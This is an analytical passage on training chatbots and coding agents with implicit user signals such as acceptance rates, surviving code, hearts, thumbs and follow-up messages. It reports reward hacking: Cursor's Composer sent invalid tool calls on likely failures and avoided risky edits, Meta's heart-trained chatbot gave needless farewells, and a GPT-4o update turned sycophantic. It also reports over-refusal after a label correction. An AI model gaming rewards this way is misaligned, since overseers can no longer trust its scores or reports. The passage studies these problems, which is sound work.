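| Copilot edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by more than a fifth, mainly because the tool showed fewer suggestions. The number accepted hardly changed. Fewer suggestions meant fewer interruptions, a benefit GitHub's users had asked for. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that the tool was supplying a lot more useful code.

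Acceptance also favours suggestions that are easy to accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) says the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, producing overlong completions with too many comments. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) had already found that using acceptance as the reward for deciding what to display can lower the quality of suggestions.

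Whether a suggestion is accepted depends a great deal on the programmer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. They predicted acceptance before the programmer saw the suggestion, with 92% accuracy on a test set balanced between acceptances and rejections. Two of the most important predictors were the programmer's past acceptance rate and the version of the editor. Users of older versions accepted more, although newer versions tended to come with newer models. Perhaps the newer models were worse, or perhaps people who put off updates are less fussy about code. A reward model trained on this log could treat differences in past acceptance rate or editor version as differences in the suggestions.

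Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested whether people assess the suggestions they accept. They gave 55 programming students a completion tool that occasionally made a deliberately bad suggestion, such as decreasing a counter that should increase. Students who accepted suggestions more often also accepted more of the bad ones (correlation 0.73). This is partly arithmetic, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the bad suggestions too. But students with higher acceptance rates did not write better programs either (correlation with number of tests passed −0.10).

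In the same study, a log of Tab presses alone would not show what students did with suggestions after accepting them. The average student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged, accepted another 17.7 and immediately edited them, and accepted 0.6 and deleted them. Students also typed out an average of 1.3 suggestions by hand, which such a log would miss.

Evidence that accepted suggestions reflect productivity comes largely from programmers' own impressions. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review, attributes the measure's popularity partly to a GitHub study that found a strong correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity. It also repeats a warning that relying on acceptance can make a tool seem more useful without improving what developers produce.

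### Edits and code that survives

What a user does after accepting a suggestion can be more informative. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to train on a user's corrections:

- Teach the model to produce the edited text.
- Treat the edited text as preferred to the original.
- Use the amount of editing as a reward, with less editing scoring higher.

The second option supplies the pair of responses that a copy or a heart lacks. The third is cruder, because the size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. The students' counter needs only a two-character correction, but the program fails without it, while someone who renames every variable to suit a house style may have had no complaint about the code. Users also edit because they have changed their minds, and they leave errors alone when they haven't noticed them.

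Developers can also check whether the code is still there later. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks. The logs came from developers who had agreed to share them. About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 56% in sessions where the human wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues note that this difference could mean better code or less scrutiny. Their security scan points towards less scrutiny, since code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code from sessions where the human also wrote some. Rewarding a model for code survival would therefore have reinforced the less secure code.

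When an agent proposes a change to a public project, someone must decide whether to merge it, meaning to add it to the project. Often the person who ran the agent makes that decision, so the review isn't independent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 fixes that agents had proposed for slow software. The person who ran the agent had approved 81% of the merged fixes from OpenAI's Codex, 84% from Claude Code and 95% from Cursor. The acceptance rate was also higher in small projects (64%) than in large ones (44%).

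Merged code may survive because it works or because nobody has looked at it since. Even whose code survives longer is hard to establish. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices, such as whether to count lines or whole proposals. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed code from the autonomous agent Devin sooner than human code. Only three did after allowing for the tendency of lines in one project to change together, and shuffled labels produced as many. Code from agents that humans supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code under most choices. A training program that counts every surviving line as a separate approval also wrongly treats related lines as independent.

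Cursor now trains its coding agent, Composer, using edits that persist and users' follow-up messages. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, 2.28% more edits persisted and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement, given how delays affected conversations on Chai.

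Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of editing fell sharply until the team changed the reward. Cursor argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. That may be true when a tool stops editing, but it is less clear when users commit insecure code without reading it.

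### Reading time, mouse movements and gaze

Time is the simplest measure of reading but one of the most ambiguous, because someone who spends a minute on a response may be reading carefully, struggling to understand it or doing something else. In the student experiment, those who waited longer before acting on a suggestion accepted somewhat fewer bad ones (a correlation of −0.26) but also passed slightly fewer tests (−0.17). *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that satisfaction with a chatbot was related to the gaps between messages, but not linearly, so a developer can't simply treat longer or shorter gaps as better.

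Mouse and eye movements might show what people do with that time. Chang and colleagues paid workers to ask chatbots about Wikipedia topics. Ten times a second, a website recorded the workers' mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where they were looking. In about half of the 1,336 recorded interactions, workers saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. The team summarised each recording as features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far they read, then trained a random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, to predict the stated preference. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into.

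A reward model given only the text predicted 55% of these preferences, barely better than guessing. The random forest with mouse and gaze features reached 64%. This gain is probably overstated, because the team chose the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those it later used for testing. With all features included, accuracy was 61%. The two models are also of different types, and adding the selected features to the text-based model raised its accuracy only to 59%. Some features also cover the whole session, including the time workers spent entering the preferences being predicted.

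Mouse features contributed more than gaze features. Removing the mouse features lowered accuracy from 64% to 61%, while removing gaze lowered it to 63%. This is useful to developers because websites can record mouse movements without a camera. But the mouse features helped partly because of the page design. Long answers overflowed their text boxes, so workers had to move the mouse into a box to scroll. For short answers, the mouse followed the eyes only weakly.

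The team also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and an AI judge scored the results out of ten. Predictions from mouse movements and text improved the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone and 0.11 for the workers' stated preferences. The predictions probably did better than the stated preferences because they came with a level of confidence, which the training method used to give clear cases more weight. The stated preferences had no such information.

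The experiment shows that reading behaviour can contain some information about preference that the text lacks, but the conditions were favourable. Workers had to calibrate their webcams, ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. They knew they would have to rate every answer before continuing, which gave them a reason to read both. The team removed 24 of the 83 workers for poor-quality work, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Ordinary users skim, switch tabs and read on phones, which have no mouse pointer.

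Users also usually see one answer at a time. When workers in the study saw answers this way, the traces explained only about 5% of the variation in their scores. Predicting whether they preferred an answer to the previous one worked better, with 63% accuracy, but that test had just 248 examples and compared answers to different questions.

Ordinary logs also lack the stated preferences used to train the random forest to interpret eye movements. A company could learn how eye movements relate to preferences from paid workers and apply the result to everyone else, but it would first have to check that the same relationship holds for people who aren't paid to read. It would need to ask a sample of ordinary users which answers they preferred. It would also need their consent to record their eye movements, as Chang and colleagues' warning about covert tracking implies.

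## Thumbs and emoji reactions as a training reward

Users who tap a heart or a thumbs-up have chosen to give an opinion, so developers don't have to infer one from mouse movements or chat length. The fullest public account of training on such reactions comes from Han and colleagues, who trained on the hearts people left on the Meta AI chatbot's replies.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users could leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction, though they concede that the choice often begins with "vibes". To test the link, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of staying active varied with first-day reactions, adjusting for other first-day behaviour, such as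 the number of prompts a user sent.

Users whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 1.08 times the odds of staying, which would mean a 52% chance instead of 50%, for example. For the same difference in share, the odds were 1.05 times as high for thumbs-up and 0.93 times as high for thumbs-down. Hearts had the strongest positive link with staying, and thumbs-down had a negative link about as strong, since 1 / 0.93 is about 1.08.

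This is a correlation across users, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the replies themselves. An enthusiastic person may give many hearts and also return the next week whatever the chatbot writes. Adjusting for the number of prompts only partly corrects for this. To find out whether replies that attract more hearts also make users more likely to return, Meta would have to show such replies to a random group of users and count how many return. Its later A/B test did show them to a random group, but it measured how many hearts users gave rather than whether they returned.

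### Learning from one reply in a thousand

Meta AI users must press and hold a message, then pick the emoji, to leave a heart, and only about 0.1% of messages get one. People use visible buttons slightly more often. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google that shows thumbs beside every answer. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

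The few replies that users rate are also unusual. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in chats where users bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. Thumbs may miss some of the worst failures. In the interviews and tests behind *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but when an answer seemed harmful or the problem seemed technical, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. Participants mostly liked other designs less. One found that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray", and people were unsure how a flag next to the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down.

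A random sample of a million Meta AI replies would contain about 1,000 hearts, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. Each example contained a reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They used this dataset to train a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, here called the heart model, to output the probability of a heart. Because hearts were 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, the model's outputs are too high to read as real probabilities. (The original chatbot's replies scored 0.022 on average, about 20 times the true rate of hearts.) This matters little for training, which depends only on which of several replies scores highest.

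Given one reply that received a heart and one that did not, the heart model scores the first higher 85% of the time. But the two replies come from different conversations. If one user was saying good night and the other was asking about tax, the model could score well based on that difference alone, regardless of the quality of the replies. Training requires the model to compare several replies to the same message, and the 85% figure does not establish how well it does that.

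Han and colleagues checked this with a public dataset in which people had chosen between two responses to each prompt. They randomly discarded one response from each pair and labelled the other 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the pairs.

That is encouraging, but the check was easier than the real task. Each prompt in it was equally likely to supply a winner or a loser, so a model could not predict the label from the prompt alone. Reactions are much easier to predict from the prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different Meta product, in which people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play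 and image generation, that a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the response.

### Combining hearts with helpfulness and safety

Training used the heart model alongside two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons. For each prompt, the chatbot (a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters) wrote four replies, and training made it more likely to write replies like the one a reward model scored highest. As with InstructGPT, a penalty limited how far the chatbot could drift from its starting point.

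The team trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. The safety model's prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, for example, while the heart model's were messages from ordinary users. The team found that each reward model needed prompts of the kind it had been trained on. The drawback is that no other reward model checked whether the replies scored by the heart model were useful.

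### What happened in the A/B test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28% more. The heart figures in the table come from this test, and the other figures come from fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
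|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive version. Those percentages don't mean much, because the helpfulness model produces Bradley-Terry scores, and only the differences between these scores are meaningful. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the differences into preference rates. By this measure, the moderate version is barely worse than the baseline, since an average gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline about 52% of the time. The aggressive version is noticeably worse, with an average gap of 0.25, which means that they would prefer the baseline about 56% of the time.

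The team thinks some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable because optimizing for heart reactions takes effort away from it. The loss may also occur because some of what earns heart reactions is itself unhelpful. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a version in which the same effort went toward a third, harmless goal.

The aggressive version's 28% gain in hearts is probably real, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain may not be. Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if every prompt came from a different person, which puts the true gain between 18.7% and 37.4% for the aggressive version and between 0.7% and 18.7% for the moderate one. But Meta randomised users, and one user may leave several hearts. If everyone who gave a heart gave exactly two, the variance of the total (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) would be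 twice what the team assumed. Based on the published figures, the moderate version's gain would stop being statistically significant if the variance were just 17% higher than assumed. For the aggressive version, the variance would have to be about nine times as high. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem in their own tests of how often people use the product by averaging each user's activity before comparing the groups.

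The retention analysis that justified using hearts also predicts little benefit from the 28% increase. A rise from 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies is 0.028 percentage points, while the regression concerned differences of 10 points. Even if the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%. Among users with a 50% chance of staying, that is roughly five extra people in every 100,000. A better chatbot could keep many more people than that, since most satisfied users never leave a heart, but the regression gives no reason to expect it.

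### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often than the baseline, sometimes at odd moments. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% in the baseline, 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive version. When one user greeted the moderate version, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish to the aggressive version, it said goodbye, and it did so again after each new message.

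People often leave a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. In the training data, the chatbot usually said goodbye after the user had decided to leave. But the heart model only had to learn that farewells and hearts go together, so a chatbot trained on its scores can say goodbye whether or not the user is leaving.

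Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the aggressive version. That judgment seems too lenient toward the moderate version, in which "bye" was almost three times as common as in the baseline. Both versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. The baseline chatbot asked a user who was having a bad day what was on their mind, while a reply that scored higher with the heart model told the user that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources.

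Some of the repeated goodbyes may instead come from the chatbot imitating earlier turns of the conversation. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce their chatbot's emoji use by deleting every emoji from a reply before the reward model scored it. Emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was imitating the earlier turns of each conversation. Imitation would not explain why a chatbot says goodbye the first time, though.

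Farewells can't account for much of the gain in hearts. An additional 2% or so of the aggressive version's replies contained "bye". If each of those was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, hearts would rise by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. Farewells that use other words would add something, but most of the rest probably came from tone. The new versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, and an automatic classifier rated their replies as more positive, while the length of replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

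It is much less clear whether the cheerfulness counts as reward hacking. A person who comes to a chatbot for company may be better off with a warmer one, but saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello is a mistake. Counting heart reactions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### How far the predictions can be trusted

Earlier, Han and colleagues had tested whether the heart model could predict changes in hearts. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, scored each one's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. The team concludes that Meta could use the score to stop a release that would reduce hearts, but adds that slower signals, such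 as retention, are much harder to predict this way.

None of those ten versions had been trained to get more hearts. This is an important gap, because a score often becomes unreliable once a model is trained to raise it. The published figures allow a rough check on the two versions that were trained this way. Their average scores were 18% and 33% higher than the baseline's, and they received 9.7% and 28% more hearts, respectively. The forecasts were a bit too high, but both fall within the team's reported margins of error.

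So the heart model seems to have kept predicting hearts fairly well even after the chatbot had learned to say goodbye to users. One of the team's proposals is a stronger heart model. This would help if only well-timed goodbyes earn hearts, since a better model could learn to tell them from badly timed ones. It would not prevent behaviour that earns hearts but makes the chatbot worse. Another proposal is to count hearts only when the same reply also gets a high score for helpfulness. This looks more promising, because each reward model had its own prompts, so replies scored for hearts were not also scored for helpfulness.

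### What other developers have done with reactions

Nie and colleagues tried five signals on Meta's AI characters, including hearts, both thumbs and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They had much the same problem as Han and colleagues, this time with thumbs. Users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when they were saying thank you and good night, so the reward model learned to score flattery highly. Users also rewarded the final answer rather than the clarifying questions that had made it possible, so the model scored long answers above questions. Its scores also depended too much on how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the reply being judged.

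Two teams found the farewell problem with different buttons in different products, which suggests that it comes from how people use reactions and not from something peculiar to the heart reaction. A chatbot trained on reactions also stops asking clarifying questions, because it gets no credit for them. Jackson and colleagues saw the reverse in Cursor's coding agent, which asked too many questions because there was no penalty for asking.

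Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept two of these models, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, as secondary scores. Their system generates several replies to a real user's message and ranks them mainly with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, adding the scores from the two user-signal models. The chatbot is then trained to imitate the highest-ranked replies. Han and colleagues also picked the best of several replies, so the two methods are more similar than their names suggest. The main difference is that Nie and colleagues score the same replies with models of both annotators' judgements and users' reactions, so a reply with a pointless goodbye has to score well on both to be chosen.

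This arrangement limits the harm that reactions can do, but it probably limits the benefit too. In a small study, the team's models of thumbs-up and continued conversation largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. Where the models agree, the reactions add little. The released versions increased engagement in seven of eight tests, but the team changed many things at once, and there is no separate estimate of what the reactions contributed.

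Training a reward model on annotators' judgements does not prevent over-optimisation either. In the live test of version 12, the fifth version released to the public, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Both reward models appear to have learned from annotators. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

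OpenAI went further than Nie and colleagues would advise and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training a GPT-4o update released in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please.

### What a heart records

Replies that received hearts were typically encouraging, ended a conversation happily, or answered a factual question in a way the user took to be correct. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and decided that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Users often can't tell whether an answer to their question is right, and will reward a plausible mistake as readily as a correct answer. Nam and colleagues make the same point about programmers,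 who may be pleased with code that is subtly wrong or annoyed by correct code that they don't understand.

Conversely, the heart model sometimes gives proper refusals low scores, because hardly anyone sends a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down, even when it was right to. The team tried removing such cases from the training data with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, and in the end they kept the cases and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions trained on hearts. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase violations further, so the rise is only weak evidence that training on hearts made the model less safe.

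A reaction also can't reflect anything the user finds out later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumb. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief with Claude's help. It was much lower when a user had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these users had already written that they regretted it. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer, but the contrast is what one would expect if ratings reflect only the harm that users have noticed.

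On Meta AI, then, a heart mostly means that someone who tends to leave hearts liked the tone of a reply, often as they were ending the conversation. If hearts fall after an update, the update has probably made the chatbot colder, a change that annotators following guidelines might have missed. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart model to decide on releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

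## Judgements extracted from users' follow-up messages

Few users press a rating button, but anyone who continues a conversation has to write something, and the message often shows what they thought of the last answer. A user who writes "that's wrong" or "thanks" has rated the answer, and one who rephrases the same question probably has too. To train on these messages, a developer has to turn them into labels, usually by having a second language model read the conversation and judge how satisfied the user was.

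Companies rarely release their chat logs, so most published work uses two public collections. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models from the Chatbot Arena site. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more badly defined tasks.

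### Five kinds of feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted feedback into five categories, four of which count as negative.

| Category | Example | Cases found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
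| Ask for clarification | "Can you provide a code solution for this?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The counts come from 223 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 77 of which contained feedback. The categories are not very distinct. The first two examples are nearly the same, and when two annotators agreed that a message was feedback, they put it in different categories about a fifth of the time. Asking for clarification is only mildly negative, since someone who asks for code after an explanation may have found the explanation useful.

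The team then used Mixtral, an open language model, for the same task. It flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, and 58 of them matched the 101 cases found by hand. More than half of the passages it flagged were therefore wrong by the annotator's standard, although it never confused praise with criticism. When it was asked to find signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction without being given the categories, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before any answer.

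The method with categories extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 15 negative for each positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate about 8,400 replies that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original model, which had no chat training, 78% of the time. Training on the same number of randomly chosen replies gave a win rate of 75%, so choosing praised replies added about three percentage points.

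### How WildReward turns messages into scores

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used follow-up messages to train a reward model. Their classifier is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It reads a request, the chatbot's reply and the user's next message, then chooses one of five categories. Four of them form an ordered scale:

1. Explicit rejection: "You didn't answer my question."
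2. Error correction: "I asked for Python, not C++."
3. Positive engagement: "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?"
4. Explicit satisfaction: "Thanks, this solves it."

The fifth category is neutral, for messages such as "Okay, next question." The classifier is instructed to choose it unless there is strong evidence for another category. The team discarded the neutral cases, which left 186,000 replies from WildChat, each with a label from 1 to 4.

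These labels have an order, but the step from rejection to correction may not be as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction. The team therefore used ordinal regression, which splits each label into three yes-or-no questions: is the reply above level 1, above level 2, and above level 3? Suppose the reward model gives these probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 1 plus their sum:

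1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7

During training, the penalty depends on the probability that the model gave to each correct answer. If the label is 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the penalty is

−(log 0.9 + log 0.6 + log 0.8) = 0.84

If the label is 1, all three answers are no, and the penalty rises to

−(log 0.1 + log 0.4 + log 0.8) = 3.44

The penalty makes no assumption about the size of the steps, but the final score does, because each step can add at most one point. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method doesn't need a rejected response to compare with each reply.

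Some of the labels may not come from users. In a trial on 10,000 follow-up messages, gpt-oss-120b classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. The final dataset has a much larger share of positive cases. The team moved 12,310 neutral cases to the positive group because the user had praised a reply on the same topic within two turns, and reports that this enlarged the group by 29%. That implies about 42,000 positive cases before the change and 55,000 after it, or three in ten of the whole dataset. At the trial's ratio, the dataset's roughly 130,000 negative cases would come with only about 8,000 positive ones.

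The other labels may have come from gpt-oss-120b's own opinion of the reply. When a user's message is unclear, the classifier's instructions allow the model to label a good reply as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection.

### Where WildReward leads and where it trails

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models trained on preference pairs. The table shows percentage scores for the larger version of WildReward (8 billion parameters) and for the highest-scoring conventional model on each test.

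| Test | WildReward | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads clearly on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the factually correct response when length and style favor the incorrect one. It leads narrowly on PPE's test of correctness. It trails on the other five tests, including PPE's test of human preference, which uses the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected.

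Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward learned to give less weight to style because users complain about long answers that are wrong. That is plausible, but WildReward is built on Qwen3, a language model from 2025, while all eight models it was compared with date from 2024. A newer model may be better at recognising correct answers whatever feedback it is trained on. Training Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs would help to separate the two explanations.

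The team also used WildReward to train a chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The chatbot wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the pair consisted of the response WildReward scored highest, which was preferred, and the one it scored lowest, which was rejected. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, one of the eight rivals, scored the responses. The gains were largest on the two tests that a language model marked.

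### The effect of 572 labels

Users rarely give refusals a heart, and they often complain about them even when the chatbot was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues therefore had gpt-oss-120b check the complaints about refusals and correct the label when the request was harmful. This changed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. To measure the effect, they trained the smaller version of WildReward with and without the correction.

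| Correct choice | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Help with a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The 572 corrected labels probably matter so much because chatbots in these logs seldom refused. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1% of the WildChat replies they sampled. If the same is true of the 186,000 replies here, they include fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the corrected labels would cover at least 30% of them.

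The correction helped the reward model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, raising its average accuracy across the two kinds from 63% to 81%. But it also made the model favour refusals in general, and the model's error rate on harmless requests rose from 3% to 28%. The rule about which refusals are proper came from the researchers' instructions to gpt-oss-120b. Without the correction, users' messages produced a reward model that preferred an answer to almost any request, including most harmful ones.

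### Rewriting answers to suit the complaint

Liu and colleagues were less successful with follow-up messages. They hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 108 conversations, using the five categories of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, then tested how well GPT-4o-mini could do the same. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. It was right about 42% of messages. Since 67% of messages contained feedback, a program that flagged every message would have been more accurate.

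Peng and colleagues checked 200 of their classifier's decisions by hand and found its positive and negative labels mostly right. Their classifier had an easier task because it could label any unclear message neutral.

Praise can be a poor training signal even when it is correctly identified. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to comply. Training a chatbot on those replies would teach it to comply with harmful requests, so the team concentrated on complaints.

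GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had led to a complaint, either from scratch or using the complaint. The team trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these answers at a time. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the results for WildChat.

| Answers used for training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
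|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the one that used the content of the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, it again did worst on WildBench, and on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna but not Mistral.

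One reason may be that a complaint often reveals a wish the user hadn't stated at first. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is better for that user, but a chatbot shouldn't learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The team used a language model to sort such feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to every user with the same question. WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

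The results of Liu et al. and Peng et al. conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different methods. Liu et al. counted every rephrased request as negative, while Peng et al. required strong evidence of dissatisfaction. Liu et al. used the complaints to write new answers, then trained a chatbot to imitate them. Peng et al. kept only the verdict on the old reply and used it to train a reward model, which scored a chatbot's own answers for the chatbot to learn from. Liu et al. had GPT-4 grade what their chatbots wrote, while Peng et al. mostly tested whether a reward model could pick the better of two responses.

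Liu and colleagues also trained models on the verdicts alone, making praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. The results were again mixed. Vicuna, trained on data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, scored the same on MT-Bench but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, while Mistral, trained on data from WildChat, improved on both. This method can learn only from replies already in the log, whereas a reward model can also score new ones.

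### Why counts of feedback in WildChat differ

Peng and colleagues found feedback in about 18% of WildChat follow-ups, and Liu and colleagues found it in 30 of 34 second user turns (88%). A third count, from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), falls between these. GPT-4o classified the messages in WildChat. Excluding each conversation's opening request, 55% of messages were new requests, 36% were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and 2% were praise.

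| Count | What counts as feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Clear praise, rejection or correction | 18% of follow-ups |
| Jin and colleagues | Any new attempt at the same request, or praise | 45% of follow-ups |
| Liu and colleagues | Any of the five categories | 88% of second user turns |

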